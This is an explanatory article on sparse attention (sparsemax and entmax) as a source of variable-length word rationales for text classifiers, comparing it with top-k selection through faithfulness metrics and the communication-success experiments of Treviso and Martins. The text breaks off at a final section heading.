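# Sparse attention as a source of variable-length justifications for text classifier decisions

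## Justifying a decision by the words behind it

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews or abusive and harmless online comments. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from the numbers inside them. A common remedy is to show which words of the input led to the decision. Researchers call these words a rationale. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) requires a rationale to be short and coherent enough to read, and to suffice on its own for nearly the same prediction as the full text. Its example is a beer review in which the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" justifies five stars for the beer's look.

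Those conditions don't determine how many words to show. Suppose a classifier labels this invented film review positive: "The cast is wonderful, the songs are catchy, the jokes land and I left the cinema grinning." A method that always shows three words might return "wonderful", "catchy" and "grinning". A method that lets the number vary might also return "jokes" and "land". For a second review, "A dreadful film from start to finish", the first method must still return three words, perhaps "dreadful", "film" and "finish", while the second could return only "dreadful".

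The three-word method is an example of fixed-size selection, or top-k, which shows the k highest-scored words, with k (or a percentage of the text) set in advance for every input. Dynamic selection lets the number of words differ from input to input. Whether it gives better rationales depends on where the scores come from and on what "better" means.

### How an attention classifier weighs words

Many classifiers contain a component, attention, that gives every word a weight on the way to the prediction. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, used a typical design, which works as follows:

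1. The classifier replaces each word with a word vector, a list of 300 numbers that reflects how the word is used in a large body of text.
2. An encoder reads the sequence of vectors forwards and backwards and produces a new vector for each position. The new vector mixes in context, so the one for "land" also carries information about "jokes".
3. A small scoring function gives each position a single number, its score.
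4. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, which are positive and add up to 1.
5. The classifier multiplies each position's vector by its weight and adds up the results.
6. A final layer turns this weighted sum into a probability for each category.

A word with a large weight contributes a large share of the sum in the fifth step, so attention weights are an obvious source of rationales. But researchers dispute whether a large weight on a position shows that the word there mattered, because the encoder has already mixed the words together.

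Softmax computes the weight of word i as

weight(i) = exp(score(i)) / [exp(score(1)) + exp(score(2)) + … + exp(score(n))]

where n is the number of words. Suppose the scores for the second review are 4 for "dreadful", 1 for "film", 0.5 for "finish" and 0 for each of the other four words. The weights are then about 0.87, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.016 for each of the rest. Lowering a score shrinks its weight but never removes it, since the exponential of any number is greater than zero. Even a word with a score of −10 would keep a weight of somewhat under one in a million.

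Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, describe this in terms of the support, the set of positions with non-zero weight. Under softmax, the support is always the whole text. Softmax therefore ranks the words but does not determine which ones belong in the rationale, so someone has to set a minimum weight or a number of words. Sparse attention replaces softmax with a function that can return exact zeros, so the support itself can serve as the rationale.

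### The case against a fixed number, and the case for it

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that top-k remains the most common way to turn scores into a rationale. The value of k is usually based on an average. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label, sets k for each dataset to the average length of its human rationales. Other work uses a percentage of the text, which adapts to the length of the input but not to how much of it is evidence.

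Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) argue in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* that a single length for all inputs may leave some rationales too short to explain the prediction and make others longer than they need to be. This objection applies to both versions. The two invented reviews show both faults at k = 3. The first review's rationale loses "jokes land", and the second's gains "film" and "finish", which a reader could mistake for reasons for the decision.

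The share of a text that people mark as evidence varies. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) compared human rationales across six datasets. On average, the marked words made up 11% of the text in full-length film reviews and 35% in short review snippets. A separate k for each dataset would account for that difference, but not for differences within a dataset. In a collection of Wikipedia comments, annotators highlighted personal attacks, marking about 35% of the words in attacking comments and less than 5% in harmless ones, where the evidence is mostly the absence of anything to highlight. These figures describe what people consider evidence, and a model may use more words or fewer. Still, they make it doubtful that any single number suits every input.

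Fixed-size selection still has advantages. It works with any method that scores words and requires no change to the classifier. The reader also knows in advance how long the explanation will be, which matters when it has to fit a form. US creditors, for example, must give a rejected loan applicant the principal reasons for the decision, and Shanklin and colleagues analyse a procedure proposed by a US bank that chooses among notices of a fixed length. The inputs there are credit data rather than text, but the designer faces the same choice about length. Treviso and Martins add that long explanations burden the reader, but an upper limit would keep rationales short as well as a fixed number of words would.

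Researchers favor fixed-length justifications mainly because they make scoring methods easier to compare. If two methods each pick five words from the same text, any difference in the results comes from which words they picked. If the number of words also differs, the cause is harder to identify.

### Faithful and plausible rationales

A rationale can be faithful, plausible or both, and the two qualities are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the rationale with words that people have marked. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), for instance, reports the overlap as an F1 score, which falls when the rationale misses marked words or includes unmarked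 ones.

A rationale can be plausible without being faithful, or the reverse, because a classifier need not decide the way a person would. Suppose that nearly all training reviews that mention songs were positive, and that the classifier learned this shortcut. "Wonderful" and "grinning" would then be a plausible rationale for the first review but would misrepresent the decision. The faithful rationale would be "songs", which most readers would find odd.

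Jacovi and Goldberg describe a case with higher stakes, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, since nothing about it would make the judge suspicious. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of the explanation. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need it explained.

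A rationale can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. An experiment that finds readers doing better with variable-length rationales would therefore be evidence only of usefulness, and faithfulness would need a separate test.

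### Keeping the words and deleting them

The usual tests of faithfulness change the input and run the classifier again. DeYoung and colleagues define two scores. Let p(text) be the probability that the classifier, on reading that text, gives to the category it predicted for the full input. Then

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(full text without the rationale)

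A low sufficiency score is good: the classifier keeps its confidence when it has only the rationale to go on. A high comprehensiveness score is also good, because it means that confidence falls once the rationale is gone. With invented probabilities for the first film review, the calculation looks like this:

| Rationale | p(rationale alone) | Sufficiency | p(text without it) | Comprehensiveness |
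|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful, catchy, grinning | 0.93 | 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 |
| wonderful, catchy, jokes, land, grinning | 0.94 | 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.95 − 0.52 = 0.43 |

Three words are nearly enough to reproduce the prediction. Deleting them weakens it only moderately, because the remaining phrase "the jokes land" still supports a positive label.

Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident after losing the supposed evidence, which counts against the rationale. Negative sufficiency is harder to interpret. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) gives the example of a real review snippet in which the words "the greatest family-oriented" alone produce a higher probability of the correct label, positive, than the whole snippet does, because the remaining words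 pull the prediction the other way. In the paper's experiments on six datasets, sufficiency reflected the influence of the words outside the rationale, and a good score did not predict that training on the rationales would improve the classifier.

The two scores can also disagree sharply. Carton and colleagues give two examples, using a reversed sufficiency scale so that 1 is best and 0 worst on both measures. In one abusive comment, the annotator had marked one insult and missed another. The marked words scored 1.0 on sufficiency but 0.001 on comprehensiveness, because the second insult was enough to sustain the prediction. The opposite happened in a task of deciding whether two sentences contradict each other, where a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" down in the other. The two marked verbs scored 0.002 on sufficiency and 0.999 on comprehensiveness, because the model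 needed them for its prediction but also needed other words. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so a claim that one method is "more faithful" than another needs to name the measure.

Both scores also rely on running the classifier on text with words cut out. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) points out that such text is unlike anything the classifier saw in training, so a fall in confidence may be partly due to the broken sentences. The scores also depend on the classifier's default answer. One model in the study by Carton and colleagues predicted "no attack" even for an empty input, so an empty rationale for a harmless comment scored 0.971 on sufficiency. Carton and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each score against the model's output on empty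 text.

### Guessing the model's output

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines forward simulation as a test in which a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Treviso and Martins adapted the test to rationales by showing the reader, who may be a person or a simple program, only the selected words.

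The test is easy to run badly because some explanations give the answer away. A reader who sees "dreadful" will guess "negative" from knowing English, without learning anything about the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their experiment to address this problem. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then guessed its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and guessed again on the same new inputs. The gain between the two rounds measures what the explanations added. The new inputs also included enough of the model's mistakes that participants could not succeed just by giving the correct label.

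Under these conditions the benefits were small. On film reviews, participants guessed correctly about 63% of the time before seeing any explanations. Five explanation methods changed that figure by between −1.9 and +3.8 percentage points in pooled results from forward simulation and a related test on edited inputs. None of the changes was statistically significant, though with 32 participants the study could have missed modest effects. Hase and Bansal also found no sign that highly rated explanations helped people more on edited inputs, which is a reason not to use ratings in place of the test.

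### Why length affects the scores

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both depend on how many words the rationale contains. A rationale that consists of the entire text has a perfect sufficiency score of zero, and deleting it leaves the classifier with no words to use. Longer rationales generally score better, though an added word may not improve the scores if it is evidence against the prediction. In the table above, the five-word rationale scores better than the three-word one on both measures. That alone is not evidence that dynamic selection chose better words, because top-k with k = 5 might have done equally well.

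DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge that top-k "forces us to pick a particular threshold", and also average each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) does the same with one to five words for short texts and 1% to 5% for long ones. Zhao and Aletras avoid a cut-off by blanking out part of every word's vector, in proportion to the word's importance. All of these procedures assess how well a method scores or ranks words, so they cannot determine how many words to show.

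Comparing selections of different sizes requires holding the number of words equal in some way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) matches the word count for each input across types of explanation before scoring them. This is fair for comparing types of explanation, but it would remove the difference between fixed and dynamic selection. Matching the average word count over a whole dataset preserves that difference, because both methods then show the same total number of words, but only dynamic selection can show fewer for inputs that need few and more for inputs that need many.

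## How sparse attention decides how many words to keep

The function that replaces softmax must still return weights that are zero or greater and add up to 1. The lists of numbers that meet these two conditions form the probability simplex. For two words, the simplex is a line segment from (1, 0), where the first word has all the weight, to (0, 1), where the second has it all. For three words, it is a triangle. Each corner gives all the weight to one word, and along each edge one word has a weight of zero. Softmax always returns a point in the interior, where every weight is above zero, so dropping words requires a function that can return points on the boundary.

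### Projecting the scores onto the simplex

Martins and Astudillo define sparsemax as the list of weights in the simplex that lies closest to the scores:

sparsemax(z) = the p in the simplex that minimizes (p(1) − z(1))² + … + (p(n) − z(n))²

Here z is the list of scores and p is the list of weights. Sparsemax is a Euclidean projection, which means that p is the point in the simplex closest to z. The scores usually lie outside the simplex, and the closest point is often on its boundary, where at least one weight is zero. Take two words with scores t and 0. The first word's weight is (t + 1)/2 when t is between −1 and 1, and it is 1 when t is greater than 1. At t = 1.5, sparsemax returns weights of 1 and 0, while softmax would return 0.82 and 0.18.

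For longer lists, the solution follows from a short argument. The scores have to change until they add up to 1, and the change with the smallest squared distance is to shift them all by the same amount. A score that would fall below zero has to stop at zero, and the others then have to fall further to compensate. The result depends on a single number, the threshold τ (tau):

weight(i) = score(i) − τ if that is positive, and 0 otherwise

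The words that score above τ are the support. If there are k of them, their weights add up to 1 only when τ equals the sum of their scores, minus 1, divided by k. That leaves k itself, which the algorithm finds as follows:

1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Find the largest k for which 1 + k × (the k-th score) is greater than the sum of the top k scores.
3. Set τ = (the sum of the top k scores − 1)/k.
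4. Subtract τ from every score and replace negative results with zero.

The condition in step 2 holds when the k-th word would still have a positive weight in a support of k words. Equivalently, a word stays if the amounts by which higher scores exceed its own add up to less than 1.

### Two inputs with different counts

Suppose a classifier gives the five words of one input the scores 2.0, 1.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −1.0, and the five words of another the scores 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. Step 2 then compares these numbers:

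| k | First input: 1 + k × k-th score | First input: sum of top k | Second input: 1 + k × k-th score | Second input: sum of top k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | −4.0 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

For the first input, the condition holds up to k = 2, so the threshold is (3.5 − 1)/2 = 1.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 and 0. For the second input, it holds up to k = 4, so the threshold is (3.4 − 1)/4 = 0.6 and the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

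Top-k with k = 3 would get both inputs wrong by this standard. In the first, it would add a word that scores 1.7 and 1.2 below the two words ranked above it. In the second, it would drop a word that scores only 0.1 below the one ranked just above it and contributes a tenth of the weighted sum.

Sparsemax never gives a lower-scoring word more weight than a higher-scoring one, so its support (the words with nonzero weight) is always the k highest-scoring words for some k. Top-k selection with the same k would return the same rationale, but sparsemax sets k for each input, using only the gaps between scores. The rationale is long when many words have similar scores and short when a few words score far above the rest.

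*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule outside text classification. A sparse autoencoder breaks a neural network's internal activity down into a small number of concepts, and a common design fixes that number in advance. The paper's system uses sparsemax instead, and it assigned six concepts to a complex image and two to a simple one. It also reconstructed a language model's activity more accurately than the fixed-number version, but its architecture differed in other ways, so the variable count may not be the cause.

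In an example from Martins and Astudillo, a trained network had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence described a girl in a pink coat with a yellow toy golf club, and the second said that a girl was wearing a blue jacket. Sparsemax kept four words of the first sentence, "a pink coat" and "yellow". The pink coat contradicts the blue jacket, but "yellow" describes the golf club, and a person would probably not have marked it. In the three other examples they print, sparsemax kept three, three and five words. The network with sparsemax was about as accurate as one with softmax (82.2% against 82.1%).

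If all the scores are equal, every word gets the same weight and the support is the whole text. A classifier that gives similar scores to every word in a harmless Wikipedia comment could therefore return the entire comment as its rationale, even though annotators marked almost nothing in these comments. It could never return an empty rationale, because the weights must add up to 1.

The rule also ignores the overall level of the scores. In *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018) point out that the scores (0, 1) and (100, 101) both produce the weights (0, 1). They would prefer nearly equal weights for the second pair because the relative difference is tiny. Softmax ignores the overall level too, but it would not drop a word.

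### What the dropped words contribute

The zeros have an advantage over a cut-off applied to softmax weights, because leaving out positions with zero weight does not change the weighted sum. *EntmaxKV* (Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso, 2026) proves this in a study of how to skip parts of a long text without changing a language model's output. With softmax, any omission can change the sum. If the omitted positions had a share δ of the total weight, and the remaining weights are rescaled to add to 1, the sum can move by as much as 2Bδ, where B is an upper limit on the length of the vectors.

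The words outside the top three have 10% of the softmax weight in the first input above and 30% in the second, so a reader who sees only the top three words of the second input misses almost a third of what the classifier averaged. Under sparsemax, the vectors at positions outside the support add nothing to the average.

### Between softmax and sparsemax

Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, place softmax and sparsemax in one family, called α-entmax, with a parameter α (alpha) of 1 or more. Each member returns the weights that maximize a sum of two parts:

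α-entmax(z) = the p in the simplex that maximizes p(1)z(1) + … + p(n)z(n) + H(p)

The first part is largest when the highest-scored word has all the weight. The second, H, is an entropy, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread, and it is largest when all the weights are equal. For α above 1,

H(p) = [(p(1) − p(1)^α) + … + (p(n) − p(n)^α)] / [α(α − 1)]

As α approaches 1, H becomes Shannon entropy and the result is softmax. At α = 2, the result is sparsemax.

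Softmax never gives a word zero weight because of its entropy term. Shannon entropy has an infinite slope at zero, so moving a tiny amount of weight to a word always increases the sum of the weighted average score and the entropy, however low the word's score. For any α above 1, the slope at zero is finite. If a word's score is low enough, giving it weight lowers the average score more than it raises the entropy, so the best weight is exactly zero.

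The solution again uses a threshold, τ. It multiplies each score by α − 1, subtracts τ, replaces negative results with zero and raises the rest to the power 1/(α − 1). A higher α usually means fewer words. The top word gets all the weight only if its score exceeds the next highest by at least 1/(α − 1), which is 1 for sparsemax and 2 for 1.5-entmax. Softmax always gives the other words some weight, however large the gap.

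For 1.5-entmax, the procedure amounts to halving the scores, subtracting τ, clipping at zero and squaring. Peters and colleagues give an exact algorithm for τ. If M is the mean of the top k halved scores and S the sum of their squared differences from M, then

τ = M − √((1 − S)/k)

and the right k is the one for which τ falls between the k-th and the next halved score. (If k covers all the words, τ only has to lie below the last one.) In the first input, the top two halved scores are 1 and 0.75. That makes M = 0.875, S = 0.031 and τ ≈ 0.18. The third halved score is 0.15, just below the threshold, so the support has two words. In the second input τ is about −0.07, below all five halved scores, and every word stays:

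| Function | Weights, first input | Words kept | Weights, second input | Words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.50, 0.31, 0.09, 0.08, 0.03 | 5 | 0.26, 0.23, 0.21, 0.19, 0.11 | 5 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.67, 0.33, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.32, 0.27, 0.22, 0.18, 0.01 | 5 |
| Sparsemax | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 4 |

The fifth word of the second input has a weight of 0.014 under 1.5-entmax, less than a twentieth of the first word's. Someone who sees only the selected words can't see this difference. A small change in a word's score can also change how many words are selected. If the third word of the first input had a score of 0.4 instead of 0.3, 1.5-entmax would add it to the rationale with a weight of less than 0.001. The rationale would grow from two words to three, but the weighted sum would hardly change.

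### The count depends on the scale of the scores

Since a word stays only if the gaps above it total less than 1, anything that widens the gaps shortens the rationale. Multiplying all the scores by the same number does so without changing their order. For the second input, sparsemax then gives:

| Scores multiplied by | Weights | Words kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.275, 0.25, 0.225, 0.2, 0.05 | 5 |
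| 1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.53, 0.33, 0.13, 0, 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

The ranking is the same in every row, so top-3 would return the same three words each time, while sparsemax returns one to five words. Martins and Astudillo used this effect to predict several labels for one item. They multiplied the label scores by a constant before applying sparsemax to make the output sparser, and chose the constant on held-out data.

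Training sets the scale of the scores in an attention classifier. The scoring function typically ends by multiplying a list of numbers by a learned vector, so doubling that vector doubles every score. Training adjusts the vector and the rest of the network to reduce prediction error, regardless of whether a person could comfortably read the words that remain. If averaging forty words gives slightly better predictions than averaging four, training favors forty. In the film-review classifiers that Treviso and Martins trained, sparsemax kept about 13 words on average and 1.5-entmax about 28.

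Settings unrelated to explanation could also affect the length of the justification. For example, many developers penalize large network weights to prevent overfitting. This penalty would tend to keep the attention scores small and so leave more words in the support.

The length of the text has a less direct effect. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) prove in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* that adding a word with a low enough score leaves the other α-entmax weights unchanged, whereas under softmax every added word takes some weight from the rest. A long review can therefore have the same rationale as a short one with the same few high-scoring words, which would not be possible if the rationale were a fixed percentage of the text. But longer texts also tend to have more extreme scores. For random scores from a normal distribution, the expected gap between the highest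 and lowest grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of words. Attention then becomes more concentrated than on shorter texts and may miss words that matter.

Their remedy is to multiply the scores by a learned factor that depends on the text's length and content. They tested it on an artificial task of looking up stored values, with inputs about a thousand times longer than those in training. Accuracy was 95.3% with the learned factor and 9.3% with ordinary 1.5-entmax. Attention restricted to a fixed 32 positions did worse still, falling to 6.2% at only four times the training length. The factor is still trained for prediction, so the selected words won't necessarily make a readable explanation.

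### Adjusting the count

Laha and colleagues add a control to sparsemax. Their function, sparsegen, minimizes

(squared distance between p and z) − λ × (p(1)² + … + p(n)²)

with λ (lambda) below 1. They also allow a transformation of the scores first, but the simplest version uses them as they are. The sum of squared weights is largest when one word has everything, so a positive λ favors concentrated weights and a negative λ favors even ones. Collecting the squared terms shows that sparsegen is the same as sparsemax applied to the scores divided by 1 − λ. Setting λ = 0.5 doubles the scores and leaves the second input with three words. Values of −3, 0.8 and 0.9 reproduce the rows for 0.25, 5 and 10 in the table above.

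Unless scores are tied, adjusting λ can reduce the number of words kept to any smaller number. A designer could adjust λ separately for each text until exactly three words remained, but this would be the same as top-3. The count varies between texts only because they all share the same λ. So λ makes rationales longer or shorter in general but does not fix the length for a given text.

Training could also counteract the effect of λ. If λ = 0.5 doubles the scores, a network that does better with the original weights can learn scores half as large. In practice, this compensation appears to be incomplete. Laha and colleagues trained translation and summarization models with different values of λ and found that larger values led to sparser attention on average. Adding λ did not noticeably harm quality. On French-to-English translation, sparsegen scored 37.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human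 translations, against 36.7 for sparsemax and 36.4 for softmax. However, Laha and colleagues chose the best λ by accuracy on held-out data. Someone who wanted short rationales would have to choose λ by rationale length and accept the resulting accuracy.

A model can also learn α during training. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) did this in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* for translation models, which have many attention components, called heads, working in parallel. Each head had its own α between 1 and 2, learned like any other weight. Most heads first moved towards softmax. After about a thousand training steps, some reversed and became sparser, including one whose α fell to about 1.3 before ending near 2. In the part of the model that processes the source sentence, the final α values formed two groups, one close to sparsemax and one between softmax and 1.5-entmax.

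Translation quality was equal to or slightly better than with softmax, but training ran at about 75% of the softmax speed. Like the scale, a learned α does not let the user set the length of the rationale, because it is still trained to reduce prediction error. Correia and colleagues also note that at any α above 1, the network can make attention sparser or denser by rescaling its scores. Some of their heads ended up giving weight to every word, so a rationale from one of those heads would be the whole text.

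### Why training needs no sampling

Neural networks learn by gradients. Training computes how a small change to each adjustable number in the network would affect the error, then moves the number in the direction that reduces the error. Selecting words with a yes-or-no choice interferes with this because a slight rise in a word's score usually leaves the choice unchanged, making the computed effect zero, until at some point the choice flips abruptly.

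Select-then-predict models, in which one part picks words and another predicts from those words only, face this problem. Lei and colleagues' version randomly samples words during training, using a learned probability for each word, and estimates the gradient from the samples. *SPECTRA* (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021) describes such models as hard to train because the estimates are noisy and the results are sensitive to training settings and vary between runs.

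Sparsemax avoids sampling because its weights change continuously, with a word entering the support at a weight of zero. Within a support of k words, raising one word's score by a small amount d raises its weight by d × (1 − 1/k) and lowers each of the other weights by d/k. In the second input, where k = 4, raising the top score from 1.0 to 1.04 changes the weights from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.43, 0.29, 0.19 and 0.09. Training can compute these effects exactly, except at the isolated points where a word is just entering or leaving the support. At those points, it can use any of the neighboring values.

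For a word outside the support, the computed effect is zero. Raising the fifth score from 0.1 to 0.3 changes nothing, so this input provides no information about whether the classifier would do better with that word included. The word may still enter the support later, because all texts share the same scoring function and training on other inputs may raise its score above the threshold. But a useful word that starts below the threshold may take longer to find than under softmax, where every word has some influence from the start. Correia and colleagues observed a drop in α early in training, which is consistent with this, and they suggest that dense attention may be preferable while the model is still uncertain.

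Peters and colleagues observe that the sparsemax gradient depends only on which words have nonzero weight, so it is the same for the weights (0.99, 0.01, 0) as for (0.5, 0.5, 0). The 1.5-entmax gradient also depends on the size of the weights, which they think may make it more informative for training.

### The comparison with L1 feature selection

Treviso and Martins compare sparse attention with L1 regularization, an older method of dropping inputs from a model. A simple linear text classifier has one coefficient for every word in its vocabulary. L1 regularization adds a penalty to the training error, equal to a constant times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Many coefficients then become exactly zero, so the model does not use those words.

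L1 regularization and sparse attention both make the selection part of the model, whereas top-k applied to softmax weights selects words after the model has already used all of them. In the simplest case, L1 regularization subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each coefficient and stops at zero, much as sparsemax subtracts τ from each score. The main difference is that L1 regularization drops a word once, during training, for all texts, while sparse attention selects again for each text, so "songs" can be in the rationale for one review and not for another.

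With L1 regularization, a developer who wants fewer words can increase the penalty. The same penalty on attention weights would have no effect, because the weights are never negative and always add up to 1, which makes the penalty the same for every possible selection. Li, Rangapuram and Slawski (2016), in *Methods for Sparse and Low-Rank Recovery under Simplex Constraints*, analyze this problem for statistical estimation in general, and *Simplex-Constrained Sparse Bagging* (2026) addresses it when choosing which members of a group of models to keep. Both use a term that favors a large sum of squared weights, the same kind of term that sparsegen adds to sparsemax. Guerreiro and Martins likewise object that sparse attention gives no direct control over the length of a rationale, and their own method adds an upper limit on the number of words.

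A zero also means less in sparse attention than in the linear model. When L1 regularization sets the coefficient of "songs" to zero, the word cannot affect any prediction. When sparse attention gives zero weight to the position of "songs", the classifier ignores the vector at that position, but the vector for "catchy" two words later may still carry information about the songs.

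## A communication test of sparse attention and top-k words

Treviso and Martins proposed using the support of sparse attention as the rationale. They tested this by measuring how often a reader who sees only the selected words can recover the classifier's prediction. They tried both the top k words and the whole support with the same classifiers, so the results directly compare fixed-size and dynamic selection.

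### Classifier, explainer and layperson

The design borrows from signaling games, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. In such a game, one player knows something and sends a signal, and the other acts on the signal alone. In this test, a classifier reads a text and makes a prediction. An explainer receives the text and the prediction and returns a set of words from the text. It may use numbers from inside the classifier, such as attention weights, to choose them. A layperson, who may be a person or a program, sees only these words and guesses the prediction.

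The measure of success is the communication success rate (CSR). For N test texts,

CSR = (1/N) × ([L(m₁) = C(x₁)] + … + [L(m_N) = C(x_N)])

where C(x) is the classifier's prediction for text x, m is the rationale, L(m) is the layperson's guess, and each bracket is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The true label does not appear in the formula, but Treviso and Martins separately report how often the layperson's guess matches it.

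In most of the experiments, the layperson is a bag-of-words program. It has a fixed weight for each word and category, adds up the weights of the words it receives, regardless of their order, and picks the category with the highest total. Treviso and Martins kept this program simple because a powerful one might succeed even with poor rationales. However, they trained a new layperson for each explainer on rationales paired with the classifier's predictions, so it could learn any regular link between the two, including links that would mean nothing to a person.

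### The datasets and classifiers

The experiments used five English datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Categories | Average words | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | sentiment of short film-review snippets | 2 | 19 | 1,821 |
| IMDB | sentiment of full film reviews | 2 | 280 | 25,000 |
| AgNews | world or business news | 2 | 38 | 20,000 |
| Yelp | star rating of customer reviews | 5 | 130 | 1,000,000 |
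| SNLI | relation between two sentences | 3 | 14 and 8 | 9,824 |

In SNLI, the classifier decides whether a premise sentence implies a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. The explainer selects words only from the premise, and the layperson sees these words and the full hypothesis.

The classifiers were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. Treviso and Martins trained versions with softmax, 1.5-entmax and sparsemax attention. The choice of attention made little difference to accuracy, which varied by less than 0.3 percentage points on the four single-text datasets and by less than one point on SNLI.

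CSR can only be compared between explainers of the same classifier, because classifiers differ in their predictions and mistakes. A bag-of-words layperson can also more easily reproduce the predictions of a classifier that itself works much like a bag of words. For the sparsemax classifier, for example, the relevant comparison is between its top k words and all the words it gave non-zero weight.

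### Top-k words against the whole support

Treviso and Martins set k to 5 for SST, 4 for SNLI and 10 for the other datasets. CSR is in percent:

| Dataset | Attention | Top-k CSR (k) | Dynamic CSR (average words) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | sparsemax | 85.23 (5) | 85.23 (2.59) | 0 |
| SST | 1.5-entmax | 85.23 (5) | 83.96 (4.65) | −1.27 |
| IMDB | sparsemax | 93.34 (10) | 93.24 (12.94) | −0.10 |
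| IMDB | 1.5-entmax | 93.32 (10) | 92.55 (28.23) | −0.77 |
| AgNews | sparsemax | 95.92 (10) | 95.92 (4.14) | 0 |
| AgNews | 1.5-entmax | 97.29 (10) | 97.30 (5.65) | +0.01 |
| Yelp | sparsemax | 82.50 (10) | 83.55 (23.86) | +1.05 |
| Yelp | 1.5-entmax | 82.20 (10) | 81.38 (60.61) | −0.82 |
| SNLI | sparsemax | 82.89 (4) | 82.04 (8.27) | −0.85 |
| SNLI | 1.5-entmax | 80.23 (4) | 77.25 (12.96) | −2.98 |

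Dynamic selection wins two of the ten comparisons, ties two and loses six. One of the wins, on AgNews, is by two articles out of 20,000.

Dynamic selection and top-k probably tied on SST and AgNews because they produced identical rationales, not because dynamic selection matched top-k with half the words or fewer. Treviso and Martins note that the top-k words are always a subset of the words in the support. If only three words have non-zero weight, top-5 returns those three and does not add two with zero weight, so both methods show the same words whenever the support has k words or fewer. The sparsemax support averaged 2.59 words on SST and 4.14 on AgNews, well below the limits of 5 and 10. The layperson's accuracy on the true labels is also identical for the two methods on these datasets, which suggests that the limit rarely or never applied. If so, the top-5 rationales on SST also averaged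 about 2.59 words.

Top-k applied to sparse attention is dynamic selection with an upper limit of k words. On SST, where the 1.5-entmax support averaged 4.65 words, a limit of 5 shortened only rationales longer than five words, and CSR was 1.27 points higher with the limit than without it.

On IMDB, Yelp and SNLI, dynamic selection showed more words than top-k on average, in one case six times as many. It had the higher CSR in only one of the six comparisons on these datasets, Yelp with sparsemax. That result comes from about 10,000 reviews, so it does not depend on a few test cases. However, Treviso and Martins report one figure per condition, with no spread over repeated training runs, and smaller gaps, such as the 0.10 points on IMDB, could easily be chance.

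They conclude that sparse attention communicates about as well as top-k without anyone having to choose k. This is a fair conclusion for sparsemax, whose CSR stays within about a point of top-k on every dataset, but less fair for 1.5-entmax, which loses up to three points. A designer must also still choose between the two functions, and on Yelp that choice changes the average rationale length from 24 words to 61.

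Randomly chosen words provide a baseline for these scores. On AgNews, ten random words gave a CSR of 92.38% with the softmax classifier, against 97.59% for its ten most attended words, so this dataset leaves little room for any method to improve on random choice. The gap is wider on Yelp, where random words gave 58.27% and the most attended words gave 81.00%. Choosing words by gradients (how strongly a small change to a word's vector would affect the prediction) gave only 70.54% on Yelp.

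### Why extra words can lower the score

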